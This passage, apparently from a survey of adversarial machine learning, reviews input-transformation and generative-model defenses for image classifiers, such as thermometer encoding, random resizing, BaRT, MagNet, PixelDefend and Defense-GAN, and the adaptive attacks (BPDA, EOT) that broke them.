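- With 4 or 8 levels, LS-PGA was stronger than these transferred examples. With 16, 32 or 64 levels it was weaker, and at 64 it left 69.37% while the transferred examples left 51.82%.
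- On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, thermometer encoding raised the accuracy of adversarially trained networks from 59.63% to 94.77% under white-box attack. Under transferred examples, it raised accuracy only from 46.77% to 48.67%.

The SVHN result is probably the most informative, because an encoding that really made the network more robust should have helped against both kinds of attack.

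### A slope for the encoder

Athalye and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with BPDA. Their differentiable stand-in for the encoder was

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For a pixel of 0.37 and ten levels, this gives 0.27, 0.17, 0.07 and then zeros. Rounding every positive entry up to 1 recovers the true code. (The printed formula rounds down, which would always give zeros.) On the backward pass, the attack uses the slopes of τ̂, which are 1 for each bit that is on and 0 for each bit that is off. The gradient for the pixel is therefore the sum of the loss's slopes for bits 1, 2 and 3.

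This is a crude guide, because bit 4 has no influence until the pixel passes 0.4, so it can't help the attacker decide whether to switch that bit on. But the attack runs the true encoder again at every step. Once bit 4 is on, its slope counts and can move the pixel back if switching it on was a mistake. Using τ̂ in the forward pass as well made the attack many times less effective.

BPDA reduced the accuracy of the thermometer network without adversarial training to 1% at half the usual budget and to 0% at 0.031. For the adversarially trained network, Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the claimed 80% accuracy under LS-PGA, then reduced it to 30% with BPDA. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) describes a second attack, which used four substitute models to craft adversarial examples against this same network.

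### What the encoding contributed

The CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 0.031 make it possible to separate the encoding from the training.

| Training | Input | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy measured by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Plain pixels | 1.7% | – |
| Ordinary | Thermometer | 50.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial | Plain pixels | 41.8% | 47% |
| Adversarial | Thermometer | 79.2% | 30% |

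The 41.8% is Buckman and colleagues' own replication of adversarial training, which came out below the 50.0% in the paper they were copying.

On its own, the encoding gave no measurable robustness. The remaining 30% accuracy came from adversarial training, which did better without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to training with LS-PGA, since a network trained against a weak attack doesn't learn to resist a stronger one. That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the 17-point gap doesn't show that the encoding itself does harm, because the two adversarially trained networks differ in both their inputs and the attack they were trained against. A fair comparison would require training a thermometer-encoded network against BPDA.

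Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) come closest to that comparison in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, which studied plain rounding. They adversarially retrained a CIFAR-10 network on images rounded to 16 levels and attacked it with BPDA at 8/255. Its accuracy under attack was 47.18%, against 45.50% for an adversarially trained network without rounding. Thermometer encoding rounds pixels in the same way and differs only in how it represents the levels, so this result suggests that the encoding would neither help nor hurt much after proper training.

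### Choosing the levels to suit the images

Evenly spaced levels don't depend on which colors occur in the images. Chen and colleagues tested whether choosing the levels better would make the approach effective. Their method counts how often each color occurs in the training images, adds the most common one to a codebook, discards every color within a set distance of it, and repeats. The filter then replaces each pixel with the nearest color in the codebook. They attacked it using BPDA, replacing the filter with a smooth approximation that averages the codebook colors and gives nearer ones more weight.

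On MNIST, where the codebook needs only two shades, the filter raised the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from 0% to 75.35% at a budget of 0.3, and that of an adversarially trained network from 92.72% to 97.24%. On CIFAR-10, a codebook of 300 colors raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 45.50% to 46.90% at 8/255. The largest gain on photographs was on ImageNet, where 500 colors raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 5.2% to 16.0% at 4/255, though the attack ran for only ten steps.

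A codebook's colors must be far enough apart that a small change can't push a pixel from one to another, but numerous enough to keep the image recognizable. These requirements conflict. With ordinary training on the filtered CIFAR-10 images and an attack budget of just 2/255, two colors gave 68.5% accuracy on clean images and 46.7% under attack, while 300 colors gave 94.4% and 20.5%.

This conflict doesn't arise on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are close to black or white. In a typical digit, an attacker can push only about 47 of the 784 pixels to the other shade, which allows 2⁴⁷ different filtered images. Chen and colleagues estimate about 300²⁷⁶ for a typical CIFAR-10 image when the filter uses 300 colors. They also proved that in the idealized case where every image consists of a few widely separated colors plus slight noise, the filter reduces the color shifts the classifier must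 withstand to a fifth of the attacker's budget.

When few pixels can change, a defender can sometimes rule out every attack. Chen and colleagues listed the shades that each pixel could reach, ran the classifier on every combination, and certified an image if all the answers were correct. At a budget of 0.1, they certified 96.43% of the MNIST test images, compared with 94.18% for the best earlier method, which was far more complicated. At 0.3, they could certify only 4.31%, mostly because the other images had too many combinations to check. The much higher accuracy at 0.3 is therefore still only a measurement against one attack.

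Using few shades doesn't by itself make a network more robust. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows clothing, with more gray. Reducing its images to two shades, picked by the same counting method, lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack from 71.53% to 66.52%.

### A separate palette for every image

*Spartan Networks* (2018) extends thermometer encoding by having the network learn the thresholds. *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses only four levels and reports that this makes adversarial training substantially more effective at large budgets.

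Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020), in *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*, gave each image its own codebook, since a single image may use only a few of the colors in the collection. A stop sign, for example, is mostly red and white. They proved that this can help on a version of MNIST in which each digit has two shades of gray at least w apart. The filter finds the midpoint between the darkest and lightest pixels and separates the pixels below it from those above it. Suppose the shades are 100 and 140. If the attacker changes each pixel by at most 9, the dark pixels stay between 91 and 109, the light ones between 131 and 149, and the midpoint between 111 and 129, so no pixel ends up on the wrong side. The guarantee holds for any change smaller than w/4. With a fixed codebook, some image always has a shade right at a border, where a change of 1 is enough to move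 it across.

Real photographs have more than two colors, and the attacker's changes also affect which colors enter the codebook. Feng and colleagues therefore added a blur that is stronger away from edges, and trained the classifier adversarially on the filtered images. The table gives accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with BPDA, at about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and RESISC45 (aerial and satellite photographs) and 4/255 for Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet).

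| Dataset | Adversarial training alone | With per-image codebook | With codebook and blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.72% | 50.14% | 51.97% |
| RESISC45 | 43.89% | 45.24% | 53.33% |
| Imagenette | 75.97% | 79.90% | 80.71% |

The codebook did not help on CIFAR-10, and most of the gain on RESISC45 came from the blur. The discretization itself clearly helped against this attack only on Imagenette, by about four points.

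Under ℓ2 attacks the gains looked much larger, with accuracy rising from 20.15% to 38.46% on CIFAR-10 and from 12.09% to 52.44% on RESISC45. Feng and colleagues set the ℓ2 budgets high enough to include every perturbation the ℓ∞ attack could make and many more. On RESISC45 the extra options lowered accuracy by less than one point, from 53.33% to 52.44%. They attribute this to the filter erasing large changes to isolated pixels. It could also mean that the ℓ2 attack failed to find stronger perturbations, since BPDA treated the codebook step as the identity and so ignored the attacker's influence on the palette. The gradient-free Square Attack did not change the overall pattern, but they gave it only 1,000 tries per image on a sample of 500 images.

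## Total variation minimization, image quilting and random resizing

Most of the filters described so far always return the same output for a given image, so an attacker can run one and see what the classifier will receive. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) argued that a strong filter should be random as well as non-differentiable. The attacker would then need one perturbation that works on a range of filtered images, with no gradient to help find it.

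"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" compared five transformations on ImageNet. Three were simple: JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction to three bits, and averaging the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops. The other two, total variation minimization and image quilting, rebuild the image.

### Rebuilding an image

Total variation minimization drops about half of the pixel values at random and fills the gaps as smoothly as it can. For an image x and a random mask X, which is 1 where a value stays and 0 where it goes, the filter returns the image z that minimizes

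‖X ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so the first term measures how far z departs from x at the values that stayed. TV(z), the total variation, measures how much neighboring pixels differ. For each color channel, it adds up the Euclidean distance between each row of pixels and the next, and between each column and the next. Guo and colleagues set λ, which controls the smoothing, to 0.03. (Their printed formula has 1 − X where the text implies X, but with half the values dropped this makes no difference.)

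Suppose a patch of sky has the value 100 throughout, and an attacker adds 8 to some pixels and subtracts 8 from others. The smoothest image that roughly fits the retained pixels is nearly flat and close to 100, so most of the perturbation disappears. But if the attacker adds 8 to the entire sky, the variation rises only along its border, so most of the change remains.

Image quilting discards every pixel the attacker has touched. The defender first collects a million 5-by-5-pixel patches from clean training images. For each position in the incoming image, the filter finds the K most similar patches in the collection and picks one at random. In effect, this rounds each patch of the image to one of the nearest entries in a very large codebook. The filter then joins overlapping patches along the least visible seam. The attacker can no longer set the classifier's input pixels directly but can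 still influence which patches the filter picks.

### What the attacker did not know

Guo and colleagues measured attack strength as the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the L2 norm of the image, and reported most of their results at a strength of 0.06. They also retrained the classifiers on transformed images, which helped a great deal.

In the black-box tests, the attacker computed adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50, while the defender filtered the images and classified them with a retrained network. With quilting, a retrained ResNet-50 classified 64% to 66% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 70.1% of clean ones. The best combination applied cropping, total variation minimization and quilting, then classified the images with a different network, Inception-v4. Its accuracy was about 71% under attack and 75.1% on clean images.

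In the grey-box tests, the attacker had the retrained network's architecture and weights but did not know that images were filtered before reaching it. The table gives accuracy in this setting. The last column is for ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples computed on several other networks.

| Attack | Random crops | Total variation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
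|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| Iterated FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

The filters look far better than adversarial training against the last three attacks, but the comparison favors the filters because, as Guo and colleagues acknowledged, the attacker did not know about them but had full knowledge of the adversarially trained network. Both the black-box and the grey-box attacks were oblivious in the sense used here. Guo and colleagues concluded that randomness was particularly crucial, but none of their attacks were designed to account for it, so the experiments could not show how much it would hinder an attack that was.

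### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, relied on randomness alone. Their filter resizes a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels a side, then places it at a random position on a black square of 331 by 331. An image 299 pixels wide has 33 possible positions along each axis and one 330 pixels wide has two, so all the sizes together give 33² + 32² + … + 2² = 12,528 patterns. The classifier needs no retraining. On clean images that all the networks classified correctly without the filter, accuracy with the filter was between 97.3% and 99.3%.

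Xie and colleagues did test attackers who knew about the filter. The figures below are for Inception-v3, an ordinary ImageNet network.

| What the attacker optimized against | FGSM, 10/255 | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network without the filter | 52.4% | 98.3% | 96.9% |
| One fixed pattern | 51.8% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| 21 fixed patterns | 32.8% | 81.3% | 62.9% |

A Carlini and Wagner attack optimized against only 21 of the 12,528 patterns reduced the defense's accuracy by about a third, which suggests that an attack on more patterns would reduce it further. Xie and colleagues thought that an attack on all the patterns at once was "computationally impossible" and might not converge.

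They also ran an experiment with only four possible positions, one pixel apart. The attacker optimized against three and the defender used the fourth. Accuracy was still 97.2% under DeepFool and 70.2% under the Carlini and Wagner attack. They took this as evidence that even tiny shifts protect the classifier. But, as with SHIELD, these two attacks produce minimal perturbations that almost any disturbance undoes.

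The filter's best-known success came in a contest at the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference. Xie and colleagues placed it before an adversarially trained network and averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns. Their entry classified an average of 92.4% of images correctly across 156 attacks and came second out of 107. The same kind of adversarially trained network without the filter scored 77.3% and came 56th. However, every defense faced the same adversarial images, so none was tested against an attack designed for it.

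### Averaging defeats both

Athalye and colleagues broke random resizing with EOT. They found that the attack on 21 patterns had overfitted to them. EOT draws new patterns at every step, so the perturbation cannot overfit to a fixed set, and the attacker never has to go through all 12,528. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy on Inception-v3 was still 0.0% at a budget of 0.031, slightly below the 10/255 at which Xie and colleagues had measured 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues tested the filter with an ordinary network, not the contest entry.

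Athalye and colleagues used different methods to attack the transformations that Guo and colleagues had tested. EOT was enough for random cropping, which is differentiable. JPEG and bit-depth reduction are not random, so they needed only BPDA, with the identity function. Total variation minimization and quilting are both random and hard to differentiate, so the attack on them combined EOT with BPDA. At a perturbation of 0.01, the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered, the strongest of the original defenses had kept over 60% accuracy. The new attack reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen wrong label every time.

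Athalye and colleagues credit the defense's designers with the point that quilting may be stronger if the attacker lacks complete information about the quilting process. The patch collection would then be something like a secret key. The 0% result applies to an attacker who has the collection.

### A barrage of transformations

One possible reply is that these filters were not random enough. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combines many weak filters into one called BaRT. For each image, BaRT selects up to ten transformations from a pool of 25 and applies them in random order with random settings. The pool includes JPEG compression, added noise, zooming, color shifts, blurring and a swirl. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that choosing k of n transformations in order gives n!/(n − k)! sequences.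 Choosing five from ten gives 30,240 sequences, more than twice the number of patterns in random resizing, and the random settings multiply this further.

The designers did use adaptive attacks. They trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation for BPDA, and averaged 40 gradients per step with EOT. NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, a blog post on the project, reports that these attacks broke every transformation used alone. With ten transformations together, a ResNet-50 kept 36% accuracy on ImageNet under attack, and targeted attacks never succeeded. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76% to 65%. The claimed 24-fold improvement is relative to the 1.5% accuracy of an adversarially trained Inception-v3, a very weak baseline.

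Part of the case for BaRT was that attacking it took so much computation. Running all the attacks took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's AI servers, and the post compares this to cryptography, where a code only has to be impractical to break. Athalye and colleagues had already rejected this kind of argument, writing that a defense is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to compute instead of one.

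The designers also compared the gradients of successive PGD steps. The average absolute cosine similarity between consecutive gradients was 0.28 without transformations and 0.016 with ten, where 1 means the same or exactly opposite directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. They concluded that no single perturbation could beat so many combinations of transformations. But the gradients would also look unrelated if the attacker's estimates of them were too noisy or inaccurate to follow.

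### Better gradients and less noise

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) found problems of both kinds. They could not get the original code or weights, so they rebuilt BaRT and trained it on Imagenette. They ran 40 steps of PGD with EOT and a perturbation limit of 16/255, changing only how the attack computed gradients through the transformations.

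| Gradient through the transformations | Full BaRT | Differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| (no attack) | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Mostly imitation networks, as in the original evaluation | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity function | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients, with imitation networks only where none exist | 25.2% | 26.1% |

Using the imitation networks worked less well than assuming that the transformations changed nothing. One reason is that each output pixel can depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, while cropping and enlarging an image can move its contents much further. The networks had also trained on unaltered images, but during an attack they received images that other transformations had already altered. Because the attack passes gradients through several transformations in a row, one bad approximation can spoil the result.

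The original evaluation therefore overstated BaRT's robustness, but BaRT's transformations and settings might also have been poorly chosen. Sitawarin and colleagues tried to build the best defense of this type, using only differentiable transformations and an automated search for the most robust settings. Even with exact gradients, ordinary EOT only reduced the tuned defense's accuracy on Imagenette from 89.0% on clean images to 70.8%.

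The remaining obstacle was variance. If the gradients from different draws vary widely, averaging a limited number of them gives a poor estimate of the true direction. Sitawarin and colleagues made three changes to improve the estimate without using more draws.

The first was to the loss. Ordinary EOT computes the cross-entropy loss separately for each draw and averages the results. The gradient of this loss nearly vanishes on draws that the network classifies correctly with high confidence, so the other draws dominate. The new attack averages the logits, which are the network's raw class scores, and then maximizes

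max over wrong classes j of F_j − F_y

where F is the averaged list of logits and y is the correct class. This gives every draw the same weight.

The second change uses the shortcuts in residual networks such as ResNet, which carry signals around blocks of layers. On the backward pass, the attack halves the gradient that comes through the blocks, so a larger share comes through the shortcuts. These gradients vary less from one random draw to the next. The third change adds momentum. The attack keeps several running averages of past gradients, some with longer memories than others, and moves in their combined direction, so the noise in any one step matters less.

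Together these changes reduced the tuned defense's accuracy on Imagenette to 6.3%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Accuracy was 23% with momentum alone and 51% with the other two changes but no momentum. On CIFAR-10, where ordinary EOT was already fairly effective, accuracy fell only from 33.8% to 29.9%. AutoAttack, even with EOT, left accuracy on Imagenette at 85.5%. It usually stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, but with a random defense that mistake may not recur on another random draw.

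The 6.3% accuracy is for the tuned defense, not BaRT. The lowest accuracy for the rebuilt BaRT is 25.2%, which is probably too high because the attack lacked these improvements. Both defenses would presumably keep more accuracy at a smaller perturbation budget, since 16/255 is four times the usual one for ImageNet. A more telling comparison is with an adversarially trained network that used no random transformations, which kept 37.1% accuracy on the same Imagenette images.

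Combining the tuned defense with adversarial training did not help much either. Sitawarin and colleagues trained the defense against 50 steps of their attack. The attack needs more than a thousand steps to reach full strength, which is too slow for training. Accuracy rose only to 8.7% on Imagenette. On CIFAR-10 it rose to 41.3%, still below the 45.3% from adversarial training alone.

Four months after these results, *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) still described BaRT as one of the few defenses that had held up against tailored attacks. Many other random filters were easier to attack, and Gao, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found that most have too little randomness to stop even standard PGD.

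### Many resolutions at once

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) returned to randomizing the input. Its method makes four copies of a CIFAR image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side and enlarges the smaller ones back to 32. It adds noise before and after the enlargement, shifts each copy by up to three pixels, and slightly alters its contrast and color. The network receives the four copies as one 12-channel input, so it needs retraining. The design imitates human eyes, which constantly make small movements and see the same object at different levels of sharpness.

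A second component uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the features in these layers still mostly represent a dog. They trained a small classifier on each of many layers and combined the outputs with a rule called CrossMax. The rule rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the median or third-highest score for each class instead of the average.

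They reported that, without adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The perturbations that fooled the network often looked like the wrong class to people too, which is typical of robust networks and seemed to rule out gradient masking.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, still found severe gradient masking. They first tested the original attack by retraining the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time. They then built a stronger attack in stages, using models trained with the released code.

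| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With a different loss and more draws per step | 11.3% | 13.8% |

For the fourth row, the averaging network was used only to compute the adversarial examples, which were then tested on the real defense. The large drop shows that CrossMax obscured useful gradients. The randomness obscured them too, and the attack needed up to 100 draws per step to overcome it. Zhang and colleagues tested only 100 images from each dataset, but the 50-point drop on CIFAR-10 is far too large to be due to chance.

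An earlier version of the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues corrected the bug, and the figures in the table come from the new version. They now save the finished images and check them with a separate program.

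Fort also questioned whether every successful attack should count against the defense. A lecture audience saw two attacked images and a short list of possible labels, and mostly chose the same wrong labels as the network, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. If a perturbation changes what people see, the network is arguably right to change its answer. But two tiny images and a restricted list of labels are weak evidence that perturbations do this, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own perturbations were recognizable.

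With the budget enforced, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a larger version of the defense. Zhang and colleagues did not attack that version because neither the model nor its training code was public. Its accuracy under their attack is unknown, but given Fort's figure, it could be less than half of the 48% first reported.

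## Projecting images onto a generative model with MagNet, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

None of the filters so far has a model of what a whole natural image looks like. Such a model might help because almost every possible arrangement of pixel values looks like static. Many researchers believe that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. A classifier trains only on images near this surface, so its training doesn't control what it does elsewhere. According to the off-manifold hypothesis, a small adversarial perturbation moves an image off the surface, where the classifier is unreliable. If so, moving the image back to the surface should undo the attack, whichever algorithm produced it.

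Nobody can define the set of natural images exactly, so a defender has to approximate it with a model trained on clean images. MagNet, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN each do this with a different kind of model.

### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, used autoencoders, which are networks trained to copy their input to their output by way of an internal representation. An autoencoder that has trained only on clean images should copy clean images well and other images badly. MagNet's detector measures the reconstruction error,

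E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ

where ae(x) is the copy, and rejects the image if the error exceeds a threshold. If the image passes, the reformer sends an autoencoder's copy of it to the classifier instead of the original. The detector is meant for images far from the manifold and the reformer for images close to it. On CIFAR-10, MagNet also compares the classifier's predictions for x and ae(x), much as feature squeezing does.

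MagNet lowered clean accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen tested ten attacks computed on the classifier without the defense, and counted MagNet as correct if it rejected an attacked image or labeled it correctly. Accuracy by this measure was above 99% for nine of the ten attacks on MNIST and 92.0% for the other. On CIFAR-10 it ranged from 76.3% to 100%.

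Meng and Chen also found that an attacker who knew the reformer's weights could fool it every time, and they thought it would be very difficult for any defense to withstand a white-box attack. They proposed a grey-box setting instead, in which the attacker knows the defense's architecture, training data and training procedure but not its weights. To make the weights hard to predict, they trained eight autoencoders together, with a penalty for resembling one another, and had MagNet pick one at random as the reformer. They compared this to the secret key in a cipher.

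On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples computed against one of MagNet's eight autoencoders left accuracy at about 0% when MagNet used that autoencoder and above 90% when it used another. When MagNet picked at random, accuracy was about 81%, roughly what would be expected if the attack failed against seven of the eight. But the attacker in this test prepared for only one autoencoder, and the test used the Carlini and Wagner attack at its lowest confidence setting, which produces minimal perturbations that are easy to undo.

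### Breaking MagNet with substitute autoencoders

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, accepted the grey-box rules. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for one small perturbation that would get past all of them, by minimizing

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ ℓⱼ(x′) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

Here ℓⱼ is small when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label to the copy from reformer j. The last term is positive when the score Dⱼ from detector j exceeds its threshold τⱼ. The attack resembles EOT, except that the attacker averages over separately trained versions of the defense instead of random draws at test time. Carlini and Wagner set their own detectors to reject 1% of clean images, ten times the rate intended for MagNet's, so that an image that passed theirs would probably pass MagNet's too.

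The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images, each time aiming for a randomly chosen wrong label. MagNet made the attack slightly harder, raising the average ℓ2 distortion it needed from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 distortion is still below the customary budget of 0.5.

MagNet has trouble even with some oblivious attacks. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) notes that it is less effective when the attack minimizes the ℓ1 distortion, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoders may not have projected images much. They had three small convolutional layers and kept the image at full size throughout, so their architecture did little to force the output onto a smaller set of images.

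Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a similar defense that trains a network on adversarial examples to make them look natural. They ran their usual attack through the network, and it succeeded every time. The cleaning step moved the attacked images further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8.

### PixelDefend

PixelDefend relies on a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each color value from those before it, going through the image row by row. Multiplying these predictions gives a probability for the whole image:

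p(X) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) first used this to check the hypothesis. On CIFAR-10, all the attacks they tried at a budget of 8/255 systematically lowered the images' probability. Random noise of the same size also moved images away from the training distribution, but it lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 92% to 87%, so an improbable image is not necessarily misclassified.

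PixelDefend tries to find the most probable image X* within a set distance of the input:

maximize p(X*) subject to ‖X* − X‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

PixelDefend uses a greedy search because an exact one would take far too long. It goes through the color values in order and replaces each with the most probable value within ε_defend of the original, given the pixels it has already cleaned. On CIFAR-10 ε_defend was 16, so for a value of 120 the search considers every value from 104 to 136. Song and colleagues called this purifying the image, and later work on generative defenses kept the word.

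The attacks in their main tests targeted only the classifier. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PixelDefend raised a ResNet's accuracy under the strongest of these attacks from 0% to 46%, but lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 85%. On Fashion-MNIST, with an attack budget of 25/255, it raised accuracy from 0% to 74%. The best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 was 70%, from a network adversarially trained with FGSM and combined with a version of PixelDefend that left an image unchanged if its probability under the generative model was already high enough. Adversarial training without PixelDefend reached at most 32%.

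Song and colleagues tried attacking the whole system. They unrolled the purification into one very deep network and computed gradients through it, but the gradients vanished and the attack returned the original images unchanged. The attack took ten hours to process 100 images. They also argued that a perturbation that fooled either the classifier or the PixelCNN would seldom fool the other, because the two were trained separately.

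Athalye and colleagues avoided backpropagating through the unrolled network by using BPDA with the identity function, a reasonable stand-in because PixelDefend changes a color value by at most 16. With perturbations of up to 0.031, the attack reduced accuracy to 9% on a classifier with 95% clean accuracy. PixelDefend also added no robustness to a network adversarially trained with PGD. The earlier gain from combining the two methods had therefore depended on weaker attacks, weaker adversarial training, or both.

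### Defense-GAN

PixelDefend keeps the input and adjusts it. Defense-GAN discards it and draws a replacement. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers z, called a latent code, into an image, and the discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. After training, the images that G can produce serve as an approximation of the manifold. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, proposed finding the generated image closest to the input,

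z* = argmin over z of ‖G(z) − x‖₂²

and classifying G(z*) instead of x. The distance has many local minima, so Defense-GAN starts from ten random latent codes, takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each, and keeps the closest result.

These settings strongly affect accuracy. In tests on MNIST with 100 steps, clean accuracy was only 70% with one starting point but 98% with ten. Clean accuracy rose with every increase in steps, from 92.7% at 25 to 99.6% at 1,600. But on FGSM examples from a substitute network, accuracy peaked at 93.3% with 400 steps and fell to 90.8% with 1,600. Samangouei and colleagues explained that a long search starts to reproduce some of the perturbation. This is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, since a more exact projection should remove more of the perturbation.

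Samangouei and colleagues also tested white-box attacks, and even gave the attacker the random starting points. On MNIST, accuracy was between 91.6% and 98.9%, depending on the classifier and the attack. On CelebA, where the classifiers sorted celebrity faces by gender, it was between 74.7% and 92.8%. They attributed these results to the search loop, because the attacker has to compute gradients back through all 200 steps.

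Their results also suggest that those gradients were of little use. The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers with Defense-GAN under FGSM at a budget of 0.3. The attacker computed the examples on one of two substitute networks for the "transferred" columns and on the defended classifier for the "white-box" columns.

| Classifier | MNIST, transferred | MNIST, white-box | Fashion-MNIST, transferred | Fashion-MNIST, white-box |
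|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.4–93.1% | 98.8% | 47.9–58.6% | 87.9% |
| B | 88.4–90.6% | 95.6% | 37.2–49.4% | 62.9% |
| C | 92.2–93.6% | 98.9% | 48.7–52.9% | 89.6% |
| D | 91.6–92.7% | 98.0% | 40.1–57.8% | 87.5% |

The attacker did better in every case without access to the defended classifier, which is a classic sign of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues pointed out, as another sign, that the Carlini and Wagner attack fooled the most vulnerable defended model only 30% of the time, even though it has no limit on the size of the perturbation.

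### Adversarial examples that the generator can draw

If x′ is an image that G can produce exactly, the closest generated image to x′ is x′ itself, and a perfect projector returns it unchanged. The attacker can therefore skip the projection and search among the generator's own images for one that looks like x but gets the wrong label. Athalye and colleagues did this on MNIST by choosing z to minimize

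‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is small when the classifier is wrong. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. The attack succeeded on every image, with an average distortion 1.46 times what the bare classifier required. In principle, then, Defense-GAN has an accuracy of 0%.

In practice these images did not fool Defense-GAN. Its search is inexact, so it returns a slightly different image from the one the generator produced, and the difference is enough to spoil the attack. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real search with BPDA and reduced accuracy to 55%, which they recorded as a partial break. *Stochastic Substitute Training* describes another attempt. It was slow because each step had to query Defense-GAN, and it was less successful than the same method had been against other defenses.

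Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, completed the break in a 2019 revision. They began with a stronger kind of attacker, who isn't tied to any real image and can search for two latent codes whose images are nearly the same but get very different predictions:

maximize over z, z′: L( f(G(z)), f(G(z′)) ) subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖₂ ≤ 2η + ε

If an attacker changes a real image x into x′, at most ε away, and the projector moves each image by at most η, the two projected images are at most η + ε + η apart, which gives the limit. Any successful attack on the projector therefore implies that there is a pair of latent codes that meets the constraint. Jalal and colleagues called this the overpowered attack because the attacker chooses both images and, in effect, where the projector's search ends. It reduced the accuracy of a simple projection defense to 0%.

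To attack Defense-GAN on real test images, they had to fix one of the two images. They searched for a latent code whose image was within the budget of the test image x and maximized the average loss over random noise:

maximize over z: E_τ [ ℓ( f( G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖₂ ), y ) ] subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

Here τ is random noise, σ sets its length, and ℓ grows as the classifier favors a wrong label over y. The noise simulates the inexactness of Defense-GAN's search. If every image near G(z) gets the wrong label, the attack succeeds whichever one Defense-GAN returns. The attack again uses EOT, with 100 noise draws per step.

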